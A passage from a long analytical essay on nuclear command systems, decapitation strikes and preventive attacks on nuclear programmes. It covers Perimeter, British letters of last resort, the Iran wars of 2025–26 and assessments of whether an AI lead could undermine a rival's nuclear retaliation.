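Blair argued in *The Logic of Accidental Nuclear War* (1993) that both superpowers had come to rely on launch on warning because neither trusted its command system to survive a first strike. If so, the vulnerability of those systems made accidental war more likely even though no one ever attacked them. The United States still keeps the option to launch on warning. Russia's published nuclear policy of 2020 allows a nuclear response if there is reliable information that ballistic missiles are on their way to Russia. It also allows one if an enemy attacks government or military sites that Russia needs for a nuclear response, even with conventional weapons. Russia thus threatens to punish an attempt at decapitation while its leaders still have the means to retaliate.

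### Perimeter

In the early 1980s Soviet leaders feared that American missiles based in Europe or on submarines could reach Moscow before they could decide how to respond. Soviet engineers had been working on a system called Perimeter, meant to make retaliation possible even if the leaders were killed. It was tested successfully in November 1984 and entered service in January 1985. Bruce Blair publicized it in the West in 1993. The fullest accounts come from Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on it, and from David Hoffman's book *The Dead Hand* (2009).

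By these accounts, Perimeter is off in normal times, and the high command switches it on in a crisis. A small crew in a deep bunker then checks whether three conditions hold: the leaders have given permission in advance, the crew has lost contact with them and with the General Staff, and a network of light, radiation and shock-wave sensors indicates that nuclear weapons are exploding on Soviet soil. If all three hold, the crew launches small command rockets, which fly across the country and broadcast the launch order to every surviving missile. The United States had a simpler equivalent, a few missiles carrying radio transmitters in place of warheads, which it retired in 1991.

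Perimeter leaves the final decision to retaliate to a few officers underground. Soviet designers considered a fully automatic version, which would have followed Schelling's theory of commitment more closely, but Hoffman reports that the leadership rejected it.

Perimeter protects the ability to retaliate by replacing both the dead leader and the destroyed transmitter. It also changes who needs the will to retaliate and when, because leaders give permission during a crisis, when they lose little by doing so, and the crew only has to follow a procedure. Yarynich thought the system made nuclear war less likely, because leaders who knew retaliation was assured would feel less pressure to fire at the first warning. The risk is that an accidental explosion and a communications breakdown might coincide during a crisis, when the system would be on.

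Soviet leaders kept Perimeter secret from the United States, the country it was supposed to deter. American planners who didn't know about it could not take it into account, so for its first eight years it could hardly deter an American attack, though it could reassure Soviet leaders. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces, Sergei Karakaev, said publicly that it still existed and was on duty.

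### Letters in a submarine's safe

Britain has kept at least one submarine armed with nuclear missiles at sea since 1969. An enemy would struggle to find it, but could destroy the government in London with a few warheads. Each new prime minister therefore writes the same letter by hand four times, one for each submarine, telling the captain what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. Each submarine's copy is kept on board in a safe. When the prime minister leaves office, officials destroy the letters unopened.

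Before opening the safe that holds the prime minister's letter of instructions, the captain of a British missile submarine has to establish that Britain no longer has a government. The tests are secret, though the historian Peter Hennessy has reported that one of them is whether BBC Radio 4 is still broadcasting. The prime minister is said to have four options: retaliate, don't retaliate, leave the decision to the captain, or put the submarine under an ally's command. The crew can fire without a code from shore, so losing contact doesn't disable the missiles.

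The letters protect the ability to retaliate very well, but do little to ensure the will to do so. A prime minister is free to tell the captain to do nothing, and an enemy can only guess what the letter says. Denis Healey, whom Harold Wilson had chosen to make the decision if Wilson was dead, later said that he would not have ordered retaliation. James Callaghan said that he would have, but could never have forgiven himself. In 2015 Jeremy Corbyn, then leader of the opposition, announced that he would never use nuclear weapons as prime minister. Because the letters are secret, a leader who is unwilling to retaliate can still deter an enemy, provided that the leader has not made that unwillingness public.

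The arrangement is much safer than launch on warning because the captain can wait for days to be sure. But if a fault cut off a crew's communications during a war in which London had not been destroyed, the crew would have to judge the situation with very little information.

### North Korea's automatic strike

On 8 September 2022 North Korea's parliament passed a law on the country's nuclear forces. If an enemy attack endangers the system that commands them, the law requires a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately", under a prepared plan, against the enemy's forces and command. A separate article allows nuclear use when North Korea judges that an attack on its leadership, even a conventional one, is imminent. South Korea had announced in 2016 that it would answer a nuclear attack by striking the leadership in Pyongyang, and later formed a special unit to do so.

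The law is a written commitment meant to make retaliation believable. Unlike Perimeter, it was public from the start, so it could influence South Korean and American planners at once. But the law can't by itself enable a missile crew to fire after Kim Jong Un is dead. Officers would need both the warheads and the authority to use them, and outsiders don't know whether they have both. The same law puts the nuclear forces under Kim's sole command, and a dictator who fears a coup has good reason not to share that power.

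If the government has set up what the law describes, it has taken a serious risk. The law's trigger is danger to the command system, so a cyberattack or a conventional raid on a bunker could satisfy it. A frightened officer might mistake a power failure for an attack. The threat is most believable if officers would follow the law literally, but a mistake would then also be hardest to stop.

### Iran's retaliation after attacks on its leaders

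In recent years, the best evidence on strikes against leaders has come from Iran, which has no nuclear weapons but has thousands of missiles and drones. The United States and Israel have killed senior Iranian figures in several attacks since 2020. The table compares three of the attacks that Iran answered with missiles.

| Attack | Main leaders killed | First retaliation | Who ordered it | Initial strength |
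|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2020 | The general Qassem Soleimani | Five days later | Khamenei's government | 15–22 ballistic missiles |
| June 2025 | The three most senior officers and the missile chief | Drones after about 6 hours, missiles after about 18 | Khamenei, with newly appointed commanders | Over 100 drones, then fewer than 100 missiles |
| February 2026 | Khamenei and dozens of others | Within about two hours | Disputed; possibly units following earlier instructions | At least 170 missiles and over 200 drones on the first day |

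Israel attacked Iran at about three in the morning on 13 June 2025. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Rising Lion's Air Offensive* (2026), about 200 fighter jets hit more than 100 targets. The strikes killed Iran's chief of the general staff, the commander of the Revolutionary Guard (the force that controls Iran's missiles) and the head of the country's wartime headquarters. They also killed the Guard's aerospace commander and the officers in charge of missiles, drones and air defence. Israel deliberately spared the political leaders.

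Two days earlier, Iran had said it had plans for an immediate counterstrike with hundreds of ballistic missiles. Rezaei, Reddy and colleagues (2025), writing for two American research groups on the day of the attack, thought Iran might have carried out only part of that plan. None of the first drones reached Israeli airspace, and Israel's defences reportedly intercepted most of the missiles that did. Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei named successors for most of the dead commanders the same day. Rezaei and colleagues called the disruption to command temporary and limited, but it lasted long enough to matter. Israel also tracked down the replacements, and killed Ali Shadmani, the new head of the wartime headquarters, four days after his appointment.

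Over the twelve days Iran fired between 370 and 550 ballistic missiles and more than 1,000 drones, according to Small Wars Journal's *Mosaic Defense and Dispersed Command* (2026). Its salvos became smaller and less coordinated as the war went on. The Institute for the Study of War (2025) attributed the smaller salvos to the destruction of launchers, while *Mosaic Defense and Dispersed Command* attributes them partly to the deaths of generals. Israel attacked launchers and generals at the same time, so their separate effects can't be determined from the results.

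**February 2026.** The second war began on 28 February, when the United States and Israel killed the supreme leader, Khamenei, in a strike on a meeting he was holding with senior officials. Institute for the Study of War (2026) reported that evening that the two countries had carried out nearly 900 strikes in the first twelve hours, that one news organisation had counted at least 40 dead leaders, and that it was unclear who was ruling Iran. The dead included the Guard's commander, whom Khamenei had promoted to replace the one Israel killed the previous June.

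This time Iran hit back faster. Israel first warned of incoming missiles about two hours after the strikes began, according to KESQ's *US and Israel launch strikes on Iran* (2026). Iran also fired at American bases and at cities around the Gulf. Its fire at Israel was much weaker than in June 2025, but its first-day fire at all targets was heavier. The Institute for the Study of War judged the response much weaker because Iran fired only two to four missiles in each of its 20 barrages at Israel. Those barrages add up to 40 to 80 missiles, and Middle East Forum's *Tehran Apologizes for Gulf Arab Strikes as Missile Capability Crumbles* reports 137 missiles and 209 drones aimed at the United Arab Emirates alone that day. The two missile counts together exceed the institute's total of 170 for the whole region, so that total is probably too low.

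### Who was giving the orders

The Guard had prepared for the loss of its leaders. In 2005 Mohammad Jafari, who later became its commander, introduced a doctrine called mosaic defence, under which the Guard reorganized into 31 provincial commands. CAPSS (2026) describes each as self-sustaining, with its own intelligence staff and missiles. Units can keep fighting when they lose contact with their superiors.

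On the second day of the war, Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, was asked why Iran had hit Oman, which had been mediating on its behalf. He said that military units were "independent and somehow isolated" and were following general instructions issued in advance, according to Arab Times' *Iran’s military units are acting independently* (2026). On 7 March President Masoud Pezeshkian apologized to Iran's neighbours, saying that the armed forces, "left without commanders, acted on their own authority", as quoted in The New Arab's *Iran’s Pezeshkian backtracks on apology after conservative backlash*. Missiles and drones were flying towards the Gulf states as he spoke, according to OPB's *Iran's president apologizes for strikes on neighbors as strikes pound their cities* (2026).

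Both men had an obvious motive to blame absent commanders for attacks on countries they needed as friends. Middle East Forum argues that the first day's fire was too large and too well coordinated to be the work of leaderless units. Araghchi himself claimed at about the same time that the mosaic defence gave Iran "full control" over when and how the war would end (ANA, *Iran Says It Will Decide When and How War Ends, Araghchi Asserts*, 2026). But a large, coordinated first day is evidence only against improvisation. Units following a plan they had received months earlier would also have produced one, even if no one in Tehran was alive to order it.

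The attacks on Oman and Qatar, both mediators, are then a mild example of what can go wrong when a government delegates the decision to fire. The same problem appeared in April. On the 17th Araghchi announced that the Strait of Hormuz, which carries much of the world's oil, was completely open. The next day the Guard's navy attacked ships there and closed it. The Institute for the Study of War concluded that the Guard's new commander, Ahmad Vahidi, had probably taken at least temporary control of both the fighting and the negotiations. If a government can't stop its own forces from firing, its opponents gain little by making concessions to it.

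Dispersed command may not explain Iran's quicker response in 2026, because the doctrine was 20 years old and had not prevented the confusion of 2025. Small Wars Journal's article points out that Iran also saw the second attack coming, because the United States had spent two months moving forces into the region. Units already on alert would fire sooner under any system of command.

### What the retaliation achieved

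In the first week, General Dan Caine, the senior American military officer, said that Iran's launches were down 86% from the first day, The Jerusalem Post reported. But the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Conflict with Iran* (2026) says that intelligence assessments leaked in May suggested Iran still had as much as 75% of its mobile launchers and 70% of its missiles. If these figures are roughly right, most of the drop wasn't due to destroyed weapons. Crews may have been unwilling to bring launchers into the open under constant air attack, commanders may have been saving missiles, or orders may not have been getting through.

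Iran did most of its damage by threatening and attacking shipping, which nearly halted traffic through the Strait of Hormuz. The price of oil rose from about $72 a barrel on the day before the war to $118 at the end of March. By mid-September the war had killed 18 American service members and wounded 824. The Congressional Research Service expected Iran's small boats, mines and cheap drones to be harder to eliminate than its surface fleet, most of which the United States had apparently sunk.

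The killing also seems to have strengthened the will to retaliate. In June 2025 the Lebanese armed group Hezbollah, Iran's closest ally, said it would not attack Israel on its own initiative. It attacked on 2 March 2026, citing Khamenei's death as well as Israeli operations in Lebanon, although it had suffered heavy losses and could expect more. McDermott and colleagues' account of revenge fits this change better than a calculation of expected losses does.

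Iran's clerics chose Khamenei's son Mojtaba as supreme leader on 8 March, eight days into the war. He was reportedly badly injured in the strike that killed his father, and he sends handwritten orders by courier from hiding. Couriers are fast enough for a war that lasts months, but a nuclear state that relied on them would not get an order out before the next warheads arrived.

In July Iran's new leader wrote that revenge for his father would come "whether we are present or not", according to Naharnet's *Iran supreme leader vows revenge for father's killing* (2026). Hours earlier President Trump had warned Iran against trying to assassinate him, and Gulf News' *Iran draws up target list as supreme leader vows revenge* (2026) reported his statement that 1,000 missiles were "locked and loaded". Each leader was trying to convince the other side that punishment would not depend on his own survival.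 The United States has a legal line of succession to support that claim, and Iran had just shown that it could keep fighting after its leader was killed.

Iran's government has also moved towards firing earlier. In September the state news agency described a "new doctrine" of striking first at signs of an imminent attack. On 31 October Mojtaba Khamenei ordered commanders to respond immediately to "any kind and level of threat" (Silverman 2026, *Khamenei orders Iran military response "without geographical limitations"*). This policy is close to launch on warning with conventional weapons, and a false alarm could now restart the war.

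### Why no nuclear state has faced this test

Killing Iran's leaders did not disarm the country, but the prospect of Iranian retaliation had not prevented the killings. Israel attacked in 2025, two days after Iran announced its plan for a counterstrike. Iran's weak response may have encouraged the much larger attack eight months later. In January 2026, American forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in Caracas. The vice-president took over, and Venezuela did not strike back because it had almost no way to hurt the United States.

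The attackers in all these cases had nuclear weapons and the victims didn't. An attacker can accept some stray missiles from a decapitated government if they carry ordinary explosives. If a tenth of the missiles Iran fired on the first day had carried nuclear warheads, and one in five of those had got through, the attackers and their allies would have lost three or four cities. Iran kept up some fire, which suggests that a nuclear state with similarly dispersed forces would be very dangerous to decapitate. Its surviving units might also fire at the wrong country, as Iranian units may have done when they fired at Oman.

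No government has tried to kill the leaders of a nuclear power in order to prevent retaliation. Delegation, Perimeter and the letters may have deterred such attacks, or nobody may have wanted to make one, and it is impossible to tell which from the record. The effort that nuclear states have put into the problem is better evidence of what they feared. From 1961 to 1990, the Strategic Air Command kept a general in the air at all times in an aircraft equipped as a command post. In 2025 the Congressional Budget Office expected the United States to spend more than $70 billion over ten years on modernizing its nuclear command, communications and warning systems. These governments thought they needed more than the weapons themselves, but they had decades to find the weak points and were guarding against kinds of attack that their own experts could already describe.

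## Attacks on nuclear projects before a weapon exists

A government that doubts it could punish a nuclear-armed rival can attack while the rival is still building a weapon, if it finds the project in time and can hit it hard enough.

People who judge such attacks often confuse two questions. The first is whether an attack delayed a project by destroying buildings or equipment or killing people. The second is whether the expectation of an attack deterred a government from starting a project or led it to stop. A raid on a half-built reactor may delay the project, but it happens only because the threat of a raid failed to deter the government from building it.

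### How often governments have attacked

*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) covers every case from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear infrastructure or seriously considered it. In *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, Fuhrmann counts more than a dozen occasions since 1941 on which states targeted nuclear sites or materials in countries without nuclear weapons. Several of these attacks took place during wars already under way. The Allies attacked a heavy-water plant in occupied Norway, Iraq repeatedly bombed Iran's unfinished reactor at Bushehr in the 1980s, and American aircraft hit Iraqi sites in 1991. Other attacks were considered but not carried out, including India's against Pakistan in the 1980s and the Clinton administration's against North Korea's Yongbyon reactor in 1994.

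In these data, a state was more likely to attack, or seriously consider attacking, if it had fought the other country before, if that country was highly autocratic, and if the two had very different foreign-policy interests. Fuhrmann and Kreps take these as signs that the would-be attacker expected the other side to use a bomb or become more aggressive once it had one. They found no support for the view that fear of military retaliation or international condemnation deters attackers. Fox and colleagues reran the original code in 2020 and obtained the same estimate for past fighting. Their rerun rules out a calculation error, but not a mistake in deciding which plans counted as serious.

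The finding about retaliation rests on too few cases to show that fear of it never stopped a government from attacking. In 1994 American officials thought that bombing North Korea's nuclear complex at Yongbyon could start a war that would devastate Seoul, which is within range of North Korean artillery, and Clinton negotiated instead. North Korea tested its first bomb in 2006.

### Why hidden projects are more dangerous than visible ones

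In Powell's model of preventive war, power shifts on its own, as when one economy outgrows another. A nuclear project differs because a government chooses it and can take the likely reaction into account. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro 2014) shows that this changes the result. If everyone can see the decision to build, there is no war, because the builder knows its rival would attack and so never starts. Monteiro's *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?* adds that most large and rapid shifts come from such military investments and that economic growth alone rarely causes them.

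War becomes possible when a state can hide its nuclear project. The state may hope to finish a weapon before its rivals can act, and the rivals, knowing this, may attack without conclusive evidence.

Suppose a government would lose 8 units if its rival got the bomb and 3 units if it launched an attack that was sure to work. It will attack whenever it thinks the chance that a project exists is above 37.5%. If better aircraft and bombs cut the loss from attacking to 1 unit, it will attack whenever it thinks the chance is above 12.5%. A government that attacked as soon as its estimate reached 20%, and judged the odds correctly, would hit a country with no project four times out of five. Debs and Monteiro also conclude that more effective preventive attacks are more likely to fall on states that aren't arming. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 partly over a nuclear programme that Iraq had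 abandoned years before.

The threat of attack works best against projects the threatener can see, so a determined government has a reason to hide its work. The four cases below differ a good deal in how much the would-be attacker could see.

| Case | What the attacker knew | Time it thought it had | Retaliation it feared | What the target did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, 1963–64 (no attack) | The main sites, but not which material the first bomb would use | About a year, later months | War with China in Asia | Tested a bomb in October 1964 |
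| Iraq, 1981 | The reactor's location and design, but not Iraq's intentions | Months until the reactor held fuel | Little from Iraq, which was fighting Iran | Began a secret weapons programme |
| Syria, 2007 | The inside of the reactor building, from photographs | Months until the reactor could start | War with Syria | Cleared the site; no known second attempt |
| Iran, 2025 | The main plants in detail, but not its newest one | 3–6 months to a bomb, once Iran decided to build one | Missiles, and attacks on shipping | Left the bombed plants unrepaired; may be working elsewhere |

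### China

Kennedy and his advisers considered bombing China's nuclear sites and sending in covert raiding parties, and they discussed preventive action with officials from Taiwan, according to the National Security Archive (2001). Burr and Richelson (2000), in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, describe the huge intelligence effort that accompanied these discussions. In July 1963 Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to sound out the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev about taking action against the Chinese programme, but Khrushchev showed no interest. Historians disagree about whether Kennedy had a joint strike in mind.

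A State Department study then argued that a Chinese bomb would matter less than Kennedy feared. The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017) quotes the study's judgement that a Chinese capability "need impose no new military restrictions" on how the United States answered aggression in Asia. According to the study, the United States would remain far stronger even if China had intercontinental missiles, so Washington would face much the same border clashes and support for revolutionaries as it already did. Secretary of State Dean Rusk received the study favourably. In September 1964 President Johnson's advisers decided against an unprovoked attack, and China tested a bomb a month later.

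The American decision rested on confidence that the United States could still punish China later. According to the study, China's success would neither remove the means of punishment nor make using them too dangerous, so there was no need to hurry. Bombing might not have worked anyway. American analysts expected the first Chinese bomb to use plutonium, but it used enriched uranium from a plant they thought was not yet producing enough, and a raid on the plutonium reactor would have missed that plant.

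### Iraq

Iraq had bought its Osirak reactor from France. Ford describes in *Israel's Attack on Osiraq* how Israel first tried to slow the project by diplomatic pressure while its air force planned a raid. On 7 June 1981 Israeli jets destroyed the reactor before it was fuelled, because bombing it later could have spread radioactive material over Baghdad. Iraq was at war with Iran and did not retaliate. The UN Security Council condemned the raid, and the United States delayed a delivery of fighter aircraft to Israel for a few months.

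Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* uses new Iraqi sources to argue that Iraq had no weapons programme when Israel attacked, and that the raid led it to start one in secret. The raid pushed Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route, yet ten years later the country was on the threshold of a bomb. Many people still regard the raid as the model of a successful preventive strike. In one account quoted by Duck of Minerva, a blog on international politics, it ended Saddam Hussein's nuclear ambitions for good.

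According to The National Interest's *Inevitability and Overconfidence in the Launching of War*, Braut-Hegghammer found that the earlier programme had been drifting and that the reactor's design was poorly suited to making weapons. Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux* reports that Saddam then increased the number of scientists and the funding tenfold, and that by 1987 Iraq had begun work on turning fissile material into a weapon. Iraqi scientists have some reason to describe their earlier work as innocent, so the evidence that Iraq had no weapons programme before 1981 is weaker than the evidence that its work expanded afterwards.

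The raid closed off one route to a bomb, but Saddam could have used the reactor for weapons only under the eyes of inspectors and French technicians. The 1991 war, which Iraq provoked by invading Kuwait, and the inspections that followed finally stopped its weapons programme. Israel could not have counted on either when it attacked. The Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* warns that a strike can drive a programme underground and leave the attacker with a false sense of security.

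### Syria

After Israel bombed the Osirak reactor, its government announced that it would not let an enemy develop weapons of mass destruction. Around twenty years later, Syria began building a reactor in its eastern desert with North Korean help and disguised it as an ordinary building. Israel's threat had evidently deterred Syria only from building a reactor openly, as Debs and Monteiro's argument predicts.

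In early 2007 Israeli intelligence obtained photographs taken inside a building at al-Kibar in Syria. The photographs left little doubt that the building was a reactor, though American analysts had low confidence that it was part of a weapons programme, because they had found no plant for extracting plutonium. President Bush preferred diplomacy. Israel did not want to wait until the reactor was running, and bombed it on 6 September.

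Israel's main fear was a war with Syria, which had missiles able to reach Israeli cities. It therefore did not publicly acknowledge the raid until 2018. This let President Assad deny that there had been a reactor, so he did not have to avenge it. Syria bulldozed the ruins. In 2011 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects nuclear sites, concluded that the building had very likely been a reactor.

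Syria is the best case for attacking early, because it is not known to have tried to build a weapon again after the attack. However, a civil war began there in 2011, and Islamic State later overran the area around the site. Syria had also depended on foreign help, whereas Iraq by 1981 was training its own scientists and had the oil money to pay for more.

### Iran

In June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's uranium-enrichment plants. Israel killed Iran's senior commanders during the same twelve days. Enrichment raises the share of the isotope that sustains a nuclear explosion. Reactor fuel usually needs 3–5% and a weapon about 90%. Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium at 60%, enough, the IAEA estimated, for ten bombs if enriched further.

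The attackers knew the main plants well. Inspectors had been inside them, and American specialists had studied the buried plant at Fordow for more than 15 years. They knew much less about a new plant at Isfahan, which Iran declared on 12 June 2025. The IAEA planned to inspect it on 13 June, the day the bombing began. In November 2026 the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

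American officials gave very different estimates of the damage. President Trump said the strikes had "obliterated" the programme. Within days, Price, Jalonick and colleagues (2025) reported that an early American intelligence assessment put the setback at only a few months. According to *Iran's real fortification at Pickaxe Mountain is doubt* (Croucher, 2026), Trump then claimed a setback of decades, and the Pentagon settled on one to two years.

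Later intelligence estimates were nearer the low end. The Miami Herald's *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear program, sources say* reported in May 2026 that analysts had put the time Iran needed to build a bomb at three to six months before the strikes and nine months to a year afterwards, a delay of roughly half a year. The estimate had not changed after two more months of war in 2026, partly because the United States had concentrated on conventional forces, and perhaps because few nuclear targets remained that it could easily destroy. Israel's killing of scientists may have set Iran back further than estimated.

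These figures describe how fast Iran could build a bomb, not whether it was building one. American intelligence agencies and the IAEA say Iran stopped work on a warhead in 2003, though Israel thinks Iran secretly kept parts of the programme.

Iran has let no inspectors into the bombed sites since the strikes. The IAEA's director, Rafael Grossi, said in October 2026 that the agency had seen no attempt to repair them (Free Press Journal, *Iran Has Not Rebuilt Nuclear Sites Hit By US-Israel Strikes*, 2026). But Israel and the United States believe that Iran has moved thousands of centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, into tunnels under Pickaxe Mountain, near its old plant at Natanz. The halls are thought to be at least 100 metres down, and the heaviest American bunker-busting bomb reportedly reaches only about 60 metres. According to Ben-Yishai (2026), in *Why the US and Israel have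 not struck Iran's Pickaxe Mountain*, an attack would also need proof of nuclear activity inside and fresh stocks of those bombs.

The attackers feared retaliation but went ahead, as Fuhrmann and Kreps would have expected. They suffered little for it in 2025. In *Six months into Iran war, nuclear threat remains, Hormuz is disrupted*, Ben Ari (2026) reported that by August 2026 Iran was still disrupting shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, the war was running down American weapons stocks, and the nuclear question was unresolved. That war had other aims besides the nuclear programme, so it would be wrong to attribute all of its harm to the effort to stop the programme.

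### Delay without deterrence

If one round of bombing delays a programme by six months, holding it back for ten years would take about twenty rounds, and each would have to find targets moved deeper underground after the last. Croucher notes that the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American research organisation, has called bombing Iran every few months unsustainable. Delay is most useful when the attacker can use the time, for example to hold negotiations that might end the project or to wait for a change of government that it has reason to expect.

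Bombing has not obviously helped the negotiations with Iran. In June 2026 the United States and Iran had a draft agreement under which Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium, according to Associated Press' *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026). By July they were exchanging strikes again. American intelligence analysts judged that month that military action was unlikely to soften Iran's position, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran's Negotiating Position* (2026). In October an Iranian official involved in the talks told International Business Times that Tehran would show no flexibility on nuclear policy.

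Evidence that the *threat* of attack deters is harder to find, because a government that gave up the idea of a bomb for fear of an air raid would have left no bombed site and perhaps no documents. Iran may be the best example. It halted its warhead work the year the United States invaded neighboring Iraq, then enriched uranium for years without taking the last steps to a weapon. Fear of attack could explain this restraint, but so could sanctions, diplomacy, or a decision that being close to a bomb was useful enough.

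If Iran stopped short of building a bomb out of fear, the 2025 strikes weakened the threat that deterred it. A government stops short of a red line because it expects to be safer that way. Iran stopped short and was bombed anyway, while North Korea built nuclear weapons and has not been bombed. Israeli leaders would reply that Iran had come so close to a bomb that stopping short meant little, and that by the time they were certain it had crossed the line, it would have been too late to act. These arguments may both be right, in which case the threat could not have deterred Iran for long, because Israel would have had to tolerate an Iran only months from a bomb, which it was unwilling to do.

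## Technical assessments of what an AI lead would do to a rival's means of punishment

A government that sees a rival pulling ahead in AI must decide whether to stop the rival now or rely on being able to punish it later, much like a government deciding whether to bomb a rival's unfinished reactor. To decide, it needs to know what it could still do to the rival after a breakthrough, and for how many years. No country has yet used an AI lead to disarm another, so researchers forecast from what engineers know about submarines, missiles and computer networks.

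Most of these assessments concern nuclear weapons, the hardest means of punishment to take away. James Fearon, in a September 2025 chapter for the Perry World House collection, argues that the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons would survive even superintelligence. Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, argued in June 2026 that a large AI lead could end that ability by the mid-2030s. *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, a much longer essay by Pimpale, estimates what the necessary weapons would cost.

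### Three ways to disarm a nuclear state

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy list three ways to stop a nuclear state from retaliating. The attacker can destroy the weapons before launch, disable the network that carries the launch order, or shoot down the missiles in flight.

An attacker can also combine strikes on warheads before launch with defences against those that survive. Suppose the victim has 600 warheads, roughly as many as China. If the attacker destroys 90% of them before launch and its defences stop 90% of the rest, an average of six get through. If both figures are 98%, the average falls to about a quarter of one warhead. Much of the argument over AI and deterrence is about whether AI could raise an attacker's success rates from 90% to 98%, and whether the attacker would trust those figures.

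### Finding the weapons

Missile silos don't move, so an accurate missile can hit them. Submarines and truck-mounted launchers survive by hiding. Winter-Levy explains that submarines are hard to find because seawater blocks radar, the search area covers tens of millions of square miles, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other.

AI could help find submarines by combining weak evidence, such as faint sounds, small disturbances in the Earth's magnetic field and the slight surface wake that a radar satellite can detect. Pimpale suggests adding satellites that measure depth with pulses of light, reaching about 200 metres down in clear weather, and underwater drones to follow each submarine after it is detected. Pimpale thinks the obstacle is the price of doing all this at the necessary scale, not physics.

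Specialists on submarines doubt that AI will soon make them easy to find. In *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, Sanchez (2026) examined the commonly cited technologies and found that only one, AI that processes sound from underwater microphones, could improve detection. Sanchez expects that improvement to be gradual and thinks a threat to missile submarines is "highly unlikely" in the coming decades. Brookings' *AI below the waterline* (2026) also concludes that physics keeps the seas far from transparent for now. Both studies assess known technologies, so they can't rule out a method that a much more capable AI might discover, which is what a trailing government would worry about most.

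Fearon's argument, which doesn't depend on any particular sensor, is that a disarming strike has to succeed against submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores at nearly the same moment, and nobody can rehearse it. Suppose a country has eight submarines at sea and 100 launchers on the road, and the attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each submarine and a 99% chance of destroying each launcher. If the chances are independent, the attacker has only a 24% chance of destroying them all. Raising the chances to 99% and 99.9% gives it an 83% chance, which still leaves about one chance in six that something survives, and a single submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads.

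The chances of sinking each submarine may not be independent, though. If one new method found every submarine equally well, all eight would survive or sink together, and the chance of sinking them all would be nearer 95% than 66%. But the attacker would be risking its cities on a single method it had never tried on the whole fleet at once.

Fearon reports a stronger claim by Edward Geist of RAND, who argued in *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023) that results about the limits of computation put a reliable disarming strike beyond any computer. To combine data from many sensors, a computer has to work out which signals come from the same object. With two sensors and 20 objects, there are about 2.4 quintillion ways to pair the signals. Computers can still match two lists quickly, but nobody knows a quick method that always finds the best match across three or more. Winter-Levy isn't sure about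 going as far as Geist, and there is reason for doubt. Results of this kind about computation usually concern exact answers in the hardest cases, and most rest on unproved assumptions. An attacker might manage with a good approximation. Geist also argues that the side in hiding can use AI to design better deception. This is harder to answer, because every convincing decoy is one more object to sort.

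According to Pimpale, an attacker could avoid part of the search problem by striking without warning in peacetime. Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in garrisons and most of their submarines in port during peacetime, so the attacker would have to find only the few submarines at sea. Missiles fired from submarines near the victim's coast could arrive in under 10 minutes, while the victim's leaders would need at least 15 to assess the warning and order a response. Much more accurate warheads could also be much smaller. Pimpale thinks such a strike might kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions, which would make it easier for a government to consider.

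The victim could spoil this plan without AI by sending its launchers out on the road and keeping more submarines at sea. Lalwani suggests netting over roads and dummy launchers. Fearon mentions the analyst Andrew Lim's idea that the United States, Russia and China could put missile submarines in large lakes such as Superior, Baikal and Qinghai, where no enemy vessel could follow them. A commander could also choose routes by tossing coins, and no AI could predict those choices before the order went out. These measures cost money and make accidents more likely, but a country behind in technology can carry them out.

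### Cutting off the order to fire

An attacker that can't find every weapon might try to block the launch order instead. According to Lalwani and Winter-Levy, the United States controls its nuclear forces through more than 150 systems, and some countries have command bunkers about 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct nuclear hit. Arrangements such as Britain's letters of last resort and Russia's Perimeter system are meant to allow retaliation even after the leaders are dead.

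Fearon proposes protecting these systems from hacking by "air-gapping" them more rigorously, which means keeping them physically disconnected from other networks. Orders still have to travel by radio, but crews could check them against printed tables of random codes. If each code were used only once, even an AI that could break ordinary encryption could not work out the codes, because they would have no pattern.

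A cyberattack on a rival's nuclear command network is more likely to delay retaliation than to prevent it. Winter-Levy thinks a delay could still be valuable if it gave the attacker time to hunt for submarines and launchers. But the attacker can't test its malware on the real network, and the victim might discover an intrusion hidden there for months and mistake it for the start of a nuclear attack. Fearon admits having no remedy if an AI could quickly brainwash or blackmail the people who run the network, but doubts that nuclear weapons would then be among the five worst problems.

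Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, are undecided about whether AGI would break nuclear deterrence. They point out that the weapons are old technology that nobody can hack directly, but the system for transmitting orders might be vulnerable, and the American president's sole authority to launch creates a single point of failure. A government that feared AI-guided drones would assassinate its leader could share launch authority more widely or build machines that retaliate automatically. Both steps would preserve the threat of retaliation but make accidental war more likely.

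*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a state might also enter a confrontation without knowing that a rival had already broken into its systems. This would be worse for deterrence than a weakness both sides knew about, because the state would keep making threats that only its rival knew were empty and would have no reason to repair the damage.

### Shooting down what survives

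Pimpale's case rests mostly on missile defence, because good defences would let the attacker miss a few targets. Today's defences couldn't do this. The United States has 44 interceptors designed to protect its territory from long-range missiles, each with a 55% chance of hitting its target. Firing four at each warhead would give a 96% chance of stopping it, but the United States could then engage only 11 warheads. There would be a 37% chance that at least one of those got through.

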